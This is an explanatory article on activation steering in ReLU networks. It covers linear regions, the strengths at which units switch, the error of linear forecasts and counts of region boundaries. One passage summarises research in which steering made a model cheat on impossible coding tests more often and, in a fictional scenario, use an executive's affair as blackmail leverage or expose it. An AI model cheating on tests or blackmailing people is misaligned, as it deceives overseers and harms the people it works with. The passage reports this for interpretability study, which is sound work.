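# Activation steering and linear regions: when an added vector switches units on or off, and how far its effect can be predicted

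## What is a steering vector, and what is a linear region?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. An experimenter finds a direction in the network's internal state that is associated with some trait, such as flattery or refusal, and adds a multiple of that direction to the state. The method takes little compute and often works, but its effect at a new strength or on a new prompt is hard to predict. A possible explanation is that the added vector moves the state between regions where the network follows different rules. A network whose units use the on/off function called ReLU follows one exact linear rule within each of many regions of its input space, and usually a different linear rule in the neighbouring region. When the added vector is large enough to move the state into another region, predictions made from the starting point begin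 to fail.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. At every layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, h.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer h is a running total: the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token when it enters the model) and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it without overwriting what is there, so a vector added at one layer stays in the sum for all later layers unless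 one of them adds something that cancels it.

Each layer is either an attention layer, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Most of what follows is about MLP blocks. An MLP block applies a linear map, then an activation function, then a second linear map. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers, which the first map expanded to 2,048 and the second brought back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers belongs to one of the block's hidden neurons, or units.

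Each unit computes a weighted sum of the entries of h and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, z. The activation function turns z into the unit's output, which then scales a fixed vector that the unit contributes to the stream. One can therefore write the whole block as a sum over units, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does, leaving out the biases. With the biases restored, and with σ for the activation function, it is

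MLP(h) = σ(w₁·h + b₁) d₁ + σ(w₂·h + b₂) d₂ + …

Here wᵢ holds the weights that unit i applies to its input, bᵢ is its bias, and dᵢ is the vector it contributes. The only nonlinear part of the formula is σ.

### Adding a vector

Steering replaces h at some layer with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength, in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. A negative α pushes the other way. The weights stay as they were, and the remaining layers process the shifted vector as they would any other.

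Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed the steering vector v from a single pair of prompts in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed other text. When that text began "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

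Two prompts differ in many ways besides the trait of interest, and a single pair puts all those differences into v. The usual remedy is to average. Collect prompts that show the trait and prompts that do not, and take

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

This difference-of-means vector is now widely used, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built theirs from hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what was unrelated to the trait cancelled out. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at α = 2 and recommended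 a balanced diet at α = −2. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the team restricted the range of α.

More recently, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and then removed some directions that also vary in emotionally neutral text. They measured steering strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream vector, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation.

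The team then gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that adding the "calm" vector made the model cheat on the tests less often, and adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often. The effect of the "anger" vector did not change steadily with strength. In a fictional scenario, the model had learned of an executive's affair and could use it for blackmail. Adding the anger vector at moderate strength made blackmail more common, but at high strength the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A linear extrapolation from the results at low strength would not have predicted this change.

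### A gate, two units and four regions

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Another way to write it is

ReLU(z) = g·z, with g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise.

The factor g is the unit's gate. As long as g doesn't change, the unit is linear, and its output is either z (when g = 1) or 0 (when g = 0).

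A small example has everything that matters. Let the activation be a point in the plane, h = (h₁, h₂), and let the network have two units and one output, y:

z₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 1

z₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 1

y = 2·ReLU(z₁) − 3·ReLU(z₂)

The line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the points where unit 1 is on from those where it is off. The line h₁ − h₂ = 1 does the same for unit 2. The lines cross at (1, 0) and divide the plane into four regions. Both gates are constant within each region, so we can substitute their values and simplify the expression.

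| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output y | Change in y per step of 1 in h₁ | Change in y per step of 1 in h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2 | 2 | 2 |
| off | on | −3h₁ + 3h₂ + 3 | −3 | 3 |
| on | on | −h₁ + 5h₂ + 1 | −1 | 5 |

An activation pattern records which units are on and which are off for a given input, and a linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines linear regions this way, and some authors call these sets polytopes. A region boundary is where some unit's pre-activation is zero.

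The meaning of "linear region" varies slightly between papers. In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) call a set with one pattern an activation region and use "linear region" for a set on which the output follows a single linear rule. A linear region may contain several activation regions, because a unit can switch without affecting the output. If the −3 in the example were 0, unit 2 would still turn on and off at its line, but this would have no effect on y. Crossing a line can therefore change the network's rule, by an amount that depends on the weights after the unit that switched.

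The last two columns of the table hold the slopes. For a network with many inputs and outputs these slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian J, whose entries give the change in each output for a very small change in each input. With W₁ for the first layer's weights, W₂ for the second layer's weights, and G for a diagonal matrix with the gates along its diagonal,

J = W₂ G W₁.

Alexandr and Montúfar use this product for a network with two inputs, two units and two outputs, which has the same four patterns. The regions share the same weights and differ only in G. A unit whose gate is 0 contributes nothing to the product.

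The constants in the table come from the biases, which make the map in each region a linear map plus a constant. Mathematicians call this an affine map, though in most of the literature on networks "linear" covers affine maps too. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes that without biases every line would pass through the origin, the regions would be cones, and the maps would be strictly linear.

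Real networks have many more units and several layers. In higher dimensions, each first-layer unit's boundary is a flat hyperplane instead of a line. A unit in a later layer gets inputs that have passed through earlier gates, so its boundary bends wherever it meets an earlier unit's boundary, as Gaines and Bi (2026) describe in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. Each added layer adds one G and one W to the Jacobian, which is still a single fixed matrix within any one region.

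### The slope jumps, the output does not

At a region boundary, the slope of a ReLU network's output jumps but the output itself does not, though people sometimes write that it does. The switching unit has z = 0 there, so it contributes nothing whether its gate is 1 or 0, and the formulas on the two sides give the same output. Gaines and Bi describe these networks as continuous functions made of linear pieces, with all the nonlinearity where the pieces meet.

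For example, suppose we steer the small network from h = (1, 1), where unit 1 is on, unit 2 is off and y = 2. Adding a multiple α of v = (1, 0) moves the point to the right. The output rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in α until α = 1, where unit 2 turns on and both formulas give y = 4. After that, the output falls by 1 for each further increase of 1 in α. At α = 3 it is back at 2, whereas extending the line measured at low strength would predict 8.

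### What it means to predict steering

Inside a region the arithmetic is short. The network computes f(h) = Jh + c, where c is a constant vector, so

f(h + αv) − f(h) = αJv.

Within the region, the effect of steering is α times the fixed vector Jv, so measuring the effect at one nonzero strength is enough to calculate it at any other. If α = 0.5 raises the output by 1, then α = 0.9 raises it by 1.8. For a transformer's MLP block, the effect also includes αv itself, because the steering vector stays in the residual stream alongside the block's output. The linear forecast extends this rule to any α, using the Jacobian at the unsteered activation. In the example, the forecast is exact between α = −1, where unit 1 turns off, and α = 1. Outside that range, it may be wrong.

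The effect of adding v depends on the starting point as well as the strength. At h = (2, 0.5), both units are already on, and the same v lowers the output from the first step. This is a problem in practice because people compute v once and use it on many prompts, each with its own h. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the hidden state and on the computation that follows.

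Predictability means being able to forecast the change in output at strength α from the weights and the unsteered activation, without running the steered model. Anyone who has the model can steer it and observe the effect, and at present people mostly choose α that way; Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the choice "largely heuristic". But a trial has to be repeated for each new prompt and strength, and it doesn't explain the result. The linear forecast needs only one unsteered run to find the gates, and then some matrix multiplication. The same weights and activation also give a unit's switching strength, the α at which it turns on or off, which provides some warning of where the forecast will start to go wrong.

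A steering vector's effect can be predictable even when the vector fails to steer. For example, we might correctly predict that a "calm" vector will do nothing on some prompt. A vector can also reliably produce its trait in a way that no simple forecast captures.

The exact rule f(h) = Jh + c applies to networks built only from linear maps and ReLUs. A transformer also has attention layers, which multiply activations together, and normalisation steps, which rescale them, and neither is linear within a region. Many current models also use smoother activation functions such as GELU and SwiGLU, whose gates have no sharp switching point, and experimental bilinear layers have no activation function. In all of these, one can still compute the Jacobian at the unsteered activation and use αJv as a forecast, but there is no region of known size in which that forecast is exact.

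## At what steering strength does a unit switch on or off?

A unit switches when its pre-activation reaches zero. In the first ReLU layer after the point of steering, a single division gives the strength at which this happens. Unit i receives h + αv instead of h, so its pre-activation becomes

wᵢ·(h + αv) + bᵢ = zᵢ + αsᵢ, where sᵢ = wᵢ·v.

Here zᵢ is the unsteered pre-activation, and sᵢ is the change in it for each step of 1 in α. Setting the sum to zero gives the switching strength:

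αᵢ = −zᵢ / sᵢ.

If αᵢ is positive, the unit switches at that strength. If αᵢ is negative, steering moves the pre-activation away from zero, and only steering in the opposite direction would switch the unit. If sᵢ = 0, adding v never switches the unit. Because zᵢ + αsᵢ is linear in α, it crosses zero at most once, so each unit in this layer switches at most once as steering strength increases.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, derive the same ratio for the straight line between any two inputs. In their example, a tiny network scores a loan applicant by age and income, and the line runs from age 20 with an income of $30,000 to age 30 with an income of $50,000. Along this line, one unit's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2, so the unit turns on a third of the way along. Another unit's pre-activation falls from 4 to −2, so it turns off two-thirds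 of the way along. For steering, the line starts at h and runs in the direction of v.

### The error of the linear forecast

Suppose the layer feeds one output, y = Σᵢ aᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ + αsᵢ), where aᵢ is unit i's output weight. The linear forecast keeps every unit on or off as it was at α = 0, so a unit that is off at α = 0 and turns on at αᵢ adds nothing to the forecast. After it turns on, the unit actually contributes aᵢ(zᵢ + αsᵢ) = aᵢsᵢ(α − αᵢ) to y.

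A unit that starts on and turns off has the reverse problem. Its real contribution after switching is zero, but the forecast continues its old line below zero and includes aᵢsᵢ(α − αᵢ), with sᵢ negative. Removing that term changes its sign. In both cases, the true output differs from the forecast by the same expression, and the total is

true output − forecast = sum of aᵢ|sᵢ|(α − αᵢ) over the units switched so far.

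Each unit's error is zero when the unit switches, then grows in proportion to the strength added beyond that point. The error has the same sign as aᵢ whether the unit turned on or off, because the graph of ReLU bends only upwards. If all the output weights are positive, the forecast can be too low but never too high. If their signs are mixed, the errors partly cancel, so the forecast may still be close to the true value even when a step switches many units.

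Since αᵢ = |zᵢ|/|sᵢ| for a unit that switches, its share of the error is also aᵢ(α|sᵢ| − |zᵢ|). The first term in the brackets grows with the step size α, and the second is small if the unit was close to switching before any steering. The slope |sᵢ| depends on the angle between v and wᵢ, and is largest when they point along the same line. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a vector aligned with wᵢ moves unit i about 60 times as fast as a random vector of the same length. A steering vector that resembles the input weights of some units will therefore switch those units at a lower strength, if it pushes them towards zero.

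A small |zᵢ| matters only relative to |sᵢ|. Rolnick and Körding (2019) point out in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its output weights by the same number, doesn't change what the network computes. This rescaling changes zᵢ and sᵢ but not αᵢ or the error.

### An example with three units

Let h = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0), and take three units without biases.

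| Unit | Input weights w | Output weight a | z at h | s | Switching strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1.5) | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

At α = 0, units 1 and 3 are on, and the output is 1·1 + 2·0.5 = 2. Its slope in α is 1·1 + 2·(−0.5) = 0, because the rise from unit 1 cancels the fall from unit 3. Adding a very small multiple of v therefore doesn't change the output, and the linear forecast is 2 at every strength.

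At α = 1, unit 3 turns off and no longer cancels unit 1, so the slope becomes 1 and the output reaches 3 at α = 2. Unit 2 then turns on and adds 4·0.5 = 2 to the slope, making it 3. The output is 6 at α = 3.

The forecast is too low by 4. By the error formula, unit 3 switched 2 steps earlier and contributes 2·0.5·2 = 2, and unit 2 switched 1 step earlier and contributes 4·0.5·1 = 2. The formula also accounts for the error in the two-unit network of the previous section, where the forecast was 8 and the true output was 2. One unit with output weight −3 and slope 1 had switched 2 steps earlier, which changed the output by −6 relative to the forecast.

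The strengths at which a vector switches units depend on the starting point. At h = (1, 2), unit 3 turns off at α = 3 and unit 2 turns on at α = 5, so the forecast is exact up to α = 3, compared with α = 1 from the old starting point. Moving the starting point changes the zᵢ but not the slopes sᵢ, which depend only on the weights and v.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) studies a network of this type, a small ReLU network trained to navigate a grid. Its steering method adds one vector after the first ReLU layer and another after the second. The first vector passes through the second layer's units, so the formula above gives their switching strengths.

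Steering research on language models also uses the linear forecast. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies steering along features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in the activations. It writes the change in every other feature as α times a slope, but restricts this to "small local perturbations" and uses it only to motivate a choice of predictors. In a ReLU network, the linear forecast holds exactly for positive α up to the smallest positive αᵢ.

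The output y in these formulas is a score, and a language model converts its scores into probabilities with another nonlinear function, the softmax. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the steered vector passes through a single linear map and then the softmax. This model has no units to switch, and its scores are exactly linear in α at any strength. Most tokens' probabilities still rise to a peak and then fall as α grows, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. A rise and fall in a token's probability is therefore not evidence that a unit has switched.

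### Units in later layers

A unit in a later layer receives the outputs of earlier units, so its slope along v depends on which of them are on. Within one linear region all the gates are fixed, so the unit's pre-activation is again a straight line in α. For a second-layer unit, the slope is the unit's entry in W₂GW₁v, where G again holds the first layer's gates. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) gives the general formula, with one gate matrix for each earlier layer. When an earlier unit switches, G and the later unit's slope change, so the switching strength computed at h no longer holds.

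To see this happen, add a fourth unit that takes the outputs r₁, r₂ and r₃ of the three units above:

z₄ = r₁ − 4r₂ + 2r₃ − 2.5.

| Range of α | First-layer units that are on | z₄ | Where z₄ would reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | nowhere |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | α − 1.5 | 1.5 |
| above 2 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 − α | 2.5 |

At the starting point, the fourth unit is off and its slope is zero, so a calculation from that point predicts that it never switches. When unit 3 turns off, the fourth unit's slope becomes 1, and it turns on at α = 1.5. When unit 2 turns on, the slope becomes −1, and the fourth unit turns off again at α = 2.5. It therefore switches twice along one straight line, which a first-layer unit cannot do.

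In the space of h, the fourth unit's boundary is one of the bent lines mentioned earlier. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe each later unit's boundary as a straight line in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The line bends only in the input space. The size of each bend depends on the weight between the two units whose boundaries cross there, and Rolnick and Körding used this to recover the weights of small networks from their outputs alone.

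A boundary can bend far enough to close on itself. Gaines and Bi draw an example with three first-layer units and one second-layer unit, whose boundary is a ring of six straight segments. A line that passes through the ring switches the unit once on the way in and once on the way out. Rolnick and Körding call closed boundaries relatively rare, but a single bend in an open boundary is enough for a line to cross it twice.

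In principle, units can switch on and off many times along a line. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a known construction in which 3n + 4 units produce a zigzag with 2ⁿ teeth. With n = 10, 34 units produce 1,024 teeth, so each unit must switch at least 30 times on average. However, adding random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a pre-activation in a randomly initialised network has moderate slopes and can't rise and fall many times within a limited range, so each unit should reach its threshold only a few times along a line.

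The strength at which a later unit switches still depends on earlier gates when the steering vector also reaches that unit directly, as it does through a transformer's residual stream. The unit then receives αv plus the changes αv causes in the intervening blocks. Rolnick and Körding note that with such skip connections, the bend in a unit's boundary where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary depends on all the paths between the two units.

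### Following the line from boundary to boundary

For a whole ReLU network, one can find every switch by moving along h + αv one region at a time:

1. Run the network at the current point and record each unit's gate and pre-activation.
2. Hold the gates fixed and compute each unit's slope along v.
3. Divide to find the additional strength at which each pre-activation would reach zero, and take the smallest positive value.
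4. Move to that point, flip the gate of the unit that switches there, and update the slopes of the units after it.
5. Repeat until α reaches the strength of interest.

Rolnick and Körding use steps 1 to 3 as a subroutine. Most of the switching strengths from step 3 are wrong, because another gate changes first and alters the unit's slope. The smallest one is always right, since no gate changes before it.

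Step 4 usually flips one gate. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes neighbouring regions as differing in a single entry of the activation pattern. With n units there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and moving from neighbour to neighbour avoids listing them all. Sometimes, however, more than one unit flips. If all the inputs to a later unit are off and it has no bias, its pre-activation is zero throughout the region, and it may turn on at the same moment as one of its inputs. The first version of Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) therefore checks every unit, layer by layer, after each crossing. Each check is one logical test, and the procedure is fast even with tens of thousands of units.

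Step 2 also takes little compute. Once the gates are fixed, the network is linear, so running v through it once with the biases removed gives the slopes of all the units. Each boundary crossed therefore adds roughly one run of the network, so the total compute depends on how many boundaries the line crosses.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds the same points in a different order. It cuts the line wherever a first-layer unit switches, then cuts the resulting pieces in the same way at each later layer. A layer of d units can cut each piece in up to d places, so with l layers the number of pieces can grow in proportion to d^l. Most units did not switch anywhere along the lines tested, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On very large image networks it took over an hour, mainly because of layers that output the maximum of several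 inputs. Exact methods that cover all directions at once take exponential time, and Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute ExactLine's speed to considering only a single line. Steering with a fixed vector also moves activations along a single line.

The resulting list of switching points and slopes gives the exact output at every strength. Tuning a steering vector by trying only a few values of the strength α can miss changes that happen between them. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance to an approaching aircraft and found a short range in which the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back, which a plot from sampled points did not show.

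Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured how much the slope changes along such a line. They drew lines from ordinary images to slightly altered copies that image classifiers misclassify. The slopes along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. This matters because many boundaries on a line would do little harm to a linear forecast if the slopes on either side were nearly equal. The figure may not carry over to steering vectors in language models, because the altered images came from a procedure that follows the slope to change the classifier's answer, and these directions crossed more boundaries than random ones.

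### The distance to the nearest boundary

A switching strength applies to one steering vector. A related quantity covers all of them at once, namely the distance from h to the nearest region boundary in any direction. Within the region that contains h, each unit's pre-activation has a gradient ∇zᵢ, the vector of its slopes with respect to the entries of h. The boundary that the unit would have under the current gates is a flat hyperplane at distance |zᵢ|/‖∇zᵢ‖ from h, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The distance to the nearest boundary is the minimum over all units:

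r = min |zᵢ| / ‖∇zᵢ‖.

Some of these hyperplanes lie outside the region and are not real boundaries, but the nearest one always is.

In the three-unit example, the distances are 1, 0.63 and 0.45, so r = 0.45. Any steering vector of length 1 leaves all the gates unchanged up to a strength of 0.45. The vector v = (1, 0) leaves them unchanged up to α = 1, because it approaches unit 3's boundary at an angle.

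Two groups published this formula at about the same time. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, wanted robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change to an input below a stated size can alter a classifier's answer. Their theorem compares r with the distance at which the region's linear rule would change the answer. If r is smaller, the answer can't change within r. If that distance is smaller, it is exactly the size of the smallest change that fools the network, which is generally very hard to compute.

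Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, studied the slopes themselves because people use them to explain a network's decisions. Their certificates give a distance that an input can move before its slopes may change. One version covers movement in a single direction, as steering needs. It relies on linear regions being convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. If every unit has the same state at h + αv as at h, no unit switches in between, and the forecast is exact at every strength up to α. Checking this takes one run of the steered network. Convexity also means a line never returns to a region it has left, although a single unit may return to its earlier state.

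Certifying all directions takes more computation because it requires the full gradient of every unit. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients by freezing the gates and running one input for each dimension, plus a zero vector, in parallel. This made a training step about 12 times faster than with standard backpropagation. For images with about 270,000 input values, the method still took too much computation to run without a cluster of processors, so they estimated stability from samples instead.

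In ordinary networks these distances are very small. Hanin and Rolnick measured them in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and found an average of about 0.4 to 1.5 divided by the number of units, or 0.0004 to 0.0015 for 1,000 units. In a four-layer network trained on the same data, Lee and colleagues found a median distance of 0.0006 and a maximum of 0.0091 among 10,000 test images. Croce and colleagues concluded that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees.

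Steering steps are much larger. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The smallest nonzero step would fit within a distance of 0.0006 only if the activation's length were at most 0.006. By comparison, an image with one fully white pixel has a length of at least 1, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Language model activations are not images, so this only compares scale, but it makes it unlikely that a typical steering step stays inside one region.

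Training can enlarge the regions. When Lee and colleagues added a penalty for nearby boundaries, the median distance to the nearest boundary on MNIST rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092, with accuracy unchanged at 98%. It rose to 0.0297 when they accepted 97% accuracy. Croce and colleagues penalised both nearby region boundaries and nearby decision boundaries. They could then compute the exact smallest change that fools the model for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset. Both methods work during training, so they cannot help someone who wants to steer an existing model.

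### What a certificate would guarantee for steering

If a ReLU network has a certificate of radius r at the activation h, then for any steering vector v, adding αv switches no units as long as αv is shorter than r, and the linear forecast αJv is exact. If v is known, the smallest positive switching strength gives a guarantee for that vector alone, which reaches at least as far as the certificate.

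Croce and colleagues' theorem has a counterpart here. Within the region, each token's score is linear in α, so we can solve for the strength at which one token's score overtakes another's, such as when "Sorry" overtakes "Sure" as the first word of a reply. The solution is exact if it is below the first switching strength. If it is higher, we know only that the one token does not overtake the other before the first switch.

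Both guarantees depend on the activation h as well as the weights. In the first layer after steering, the weights and v determine the slopes sᵢ, but the pre-activations zᵢ depend on h. In later layers the slopes also depend on h, because h determines which gates are open. A bilinear layer has no gates to switch, which removes part of this dependence. A certificate therefore holds for only one activation, and a 200-token reply would need a separate certificate for each token.

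A certificate also covers steering strengths only up to the first switch, even if the unit that switches has little effect on the output. In the three-unit example, unit 3 turns off at α = 1, but at α = 1.1 the forecast is wrong by only 0.1. For one layer, the error formula is more informative than the radius because it gives the size of the error after any number of switches.

Another approach checks units one at a time, without a guarantee for the whole network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) tries to prove that a unit stays on, or stays off, for every input within a fixed range of a given one. In networks trained to be robust, this succeeded for a significant fraction of the units. The fraction fell as the range grew, and in one network it fell sharply once the range exceeded the size of change the network had been trained to withstand.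 Because such a proof covers a range of inputs, it could apply to many similar activations at once. Any error in the linear forecast would then have to come from the units without such a proof.

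## How many region boundaries does a steering step cross?

Steering steps are usually much longer than the distance from an activation to its nearest region boundary, so most of them leave the region they start in. The error in the linear forecast then depends partly on how many boundaries the step crosses. The best-known results in this field instead give the total number of regions in a network's input space. Steering with a fixed vector moves the activation along a straight line, which can meet only a few dozen regions even when the total is enormous.

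### Counting regions in the whole space

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Take a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, where n is at least d. For some choice of weights, it has at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

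regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. With 2 inputs and four layers of 8 units, this comes to 4⁶ × 37 = 151,552. A single layer with the same 32 units can divide the plane into at most 529 regions. Deep networks reach the higher number by folding: a layer maps several separate parts of the input space onto the same values, so each boundary that a later layer adds there appears once in every part.

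*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) uses the same folding mechanism to bound the number of regions in a simplified transformer, in which each token attends only to the highest-scoring token. Such a model has a second kind of boundary, where two tokens tie for the highest score.

These results concern the weights that produce the most regions; a network whose weights are all zero has only one. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved that counting a given network's regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. This holds for all six definitions of a linear region that they collected from the literature. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard just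 to decide whether a network has more than one region. Under common assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can estimate the number to within an exponential factor either.

One can still count the boundaries along a single steering line, because following the line takes about one run of the network per boundary.

### The worst case along a line

In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line crosses each unit's boundary at most once. A steering step can therefore cross at most 32 boundaries, even though the 32 units divide the plane into 529 regions.

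The limit grows exponentially with the number of layers. Gaines and Bi proved that any two regions can be connected by a path that crosses at most about (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries, where m is the number of units in the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. The bound holds because, as in the worst case of Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine, each layer can cut every piece of the path into at most m + 1 smaller pieces. It also applies to a straight steering line and doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions.

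The bound is far too high to be useful for a network as large as a language model. It is about 10¹²⁹ for 32 layers of 11,008 units, the size of the open language model OLMo-7B. Gaines and Bi also computed every region of some small trained networks and estimated the largest separation between any two regions. For four layers of 16 units, the bound is 83,521, but the estimates averaged between 71 and 82, depending on the number of inputs, which is a little more than one crossing per unit.

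The estimates are rough. For a single layer of 16 units, they ranged from 19 to 23 boundaries, although no two regions there can be more than 16 boundaries apart. They also describe the shortest route between two regions, and a straight line may cross more boundaries.

### The average along a line

Worst cases need carefully arranged weights. In two papers from 2019, Hanin and Rolnick asked what happens with random ones. The first paper shows that the average number of regions along a fixed line segment, or any other fixed one-dimensional curve, is proportional to its length times the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick give an explicit upper limit for networks whose weights and biases are independent:

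average number of boundaries crossed ≤ 2 × C_grad × C_bias × number of units × length.

C_grad caps the average length of a unit's gradient, so it limits how steeply pre-activations can rise or fall. C_bias caps the probability density of a unit's bias, so it limits how tightly the biases can cluster around one value. Depth affects the formula only through these two constants.

The follow-up explains the result by counting. As the input moves along the segment, a unit's weighted sum traces a graph, and the unit switches whenever this graph meets the threshold set by the unit's bias. The number of boundaries crossed is therefore at most the total number of these meetings across all units. Suppose one unit's graph stays within a range of width 4 and rises and falls by a total of 6. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, the graph meets it 6/4 = 1.5 times on average.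 To meet it 30 times on average, the graph would have to be twenty times as steep.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) argue that a unit can switch many times if its graph swings widely, which takes large gradients, or if its graph makes many small swings with the threshold placed exactly among them. They think both ways are unlikely in a properly initialised network and hard to learn by gradient descent. They also argue that under the usual initialisation, gradients are about the same size in every layer, so a unit in a late layer adds about as many boundaries as one in an early layer.

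The formal theorem has four conditions:

- The weights come from a continuous distribution.
- The biases do too, even when all the other parameters are known.
- The gradients have bounded averages, including averages of their higher powers.
- The density of the biases is bounded.

The theorem does not apply when all biases are zero, but Hanin and Rolnick show that zero biases only reduce the number of regions.

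Training could break these conditions, so they also counted regions during training. In the first paper, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST to test accuracies of 95% to 98%. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a randomly chosen training image, with 100 lines in each of six runs. At initialisation, the number of regions on a line was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value.

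To try to increase the number of regions, the second paper gave some images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. A network with 96 units produced slightly more regions when it had more to memorise, but the change was again within a small factor. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, obtained similar counts over 100 rounds of training, though only for networks of up to 192 units on two-dimensional data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reviews earlier work on deep reinforcement learning in which the density of regions along paths through the state space decreased during training.

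About one crossing per unit is thus a reasonable first guess for a whole infinite line, and a steering step covers only part of such a line. But the theorem averages over random weights for a line chosen in advance, whereas experimenters compute a steering vector from the activations of the network they steer. A vector that lines up with many units' input weights will switch more of them than average. The lines measured in the experiments also ran through the origin, where the boundaries of units with small biases crowd together, whereas a steering line usually misses it.

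The theorem also excludes networks that use the same weights in several places, as a transformer does when it applies one MLP block to every token. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for networks with skip connections, but they did not check the details.

### How many neighbours a region has

Gaines and Bi also report that regions in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have on average at most 2d neighbours, whatever the network's width and depth. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face, so crossing one boundary leads from one to the other.

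In the plane, one can check this for a single layer. Suppose n lines cross one another, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. Each line is cut into n segments by the others, which makes n² segments in all, and the lines form (n² + n + 2)/2 regions. Every segment separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is

2n² ÷ (n² + n + 2)/2 = 4n² / (n² + n + 2).

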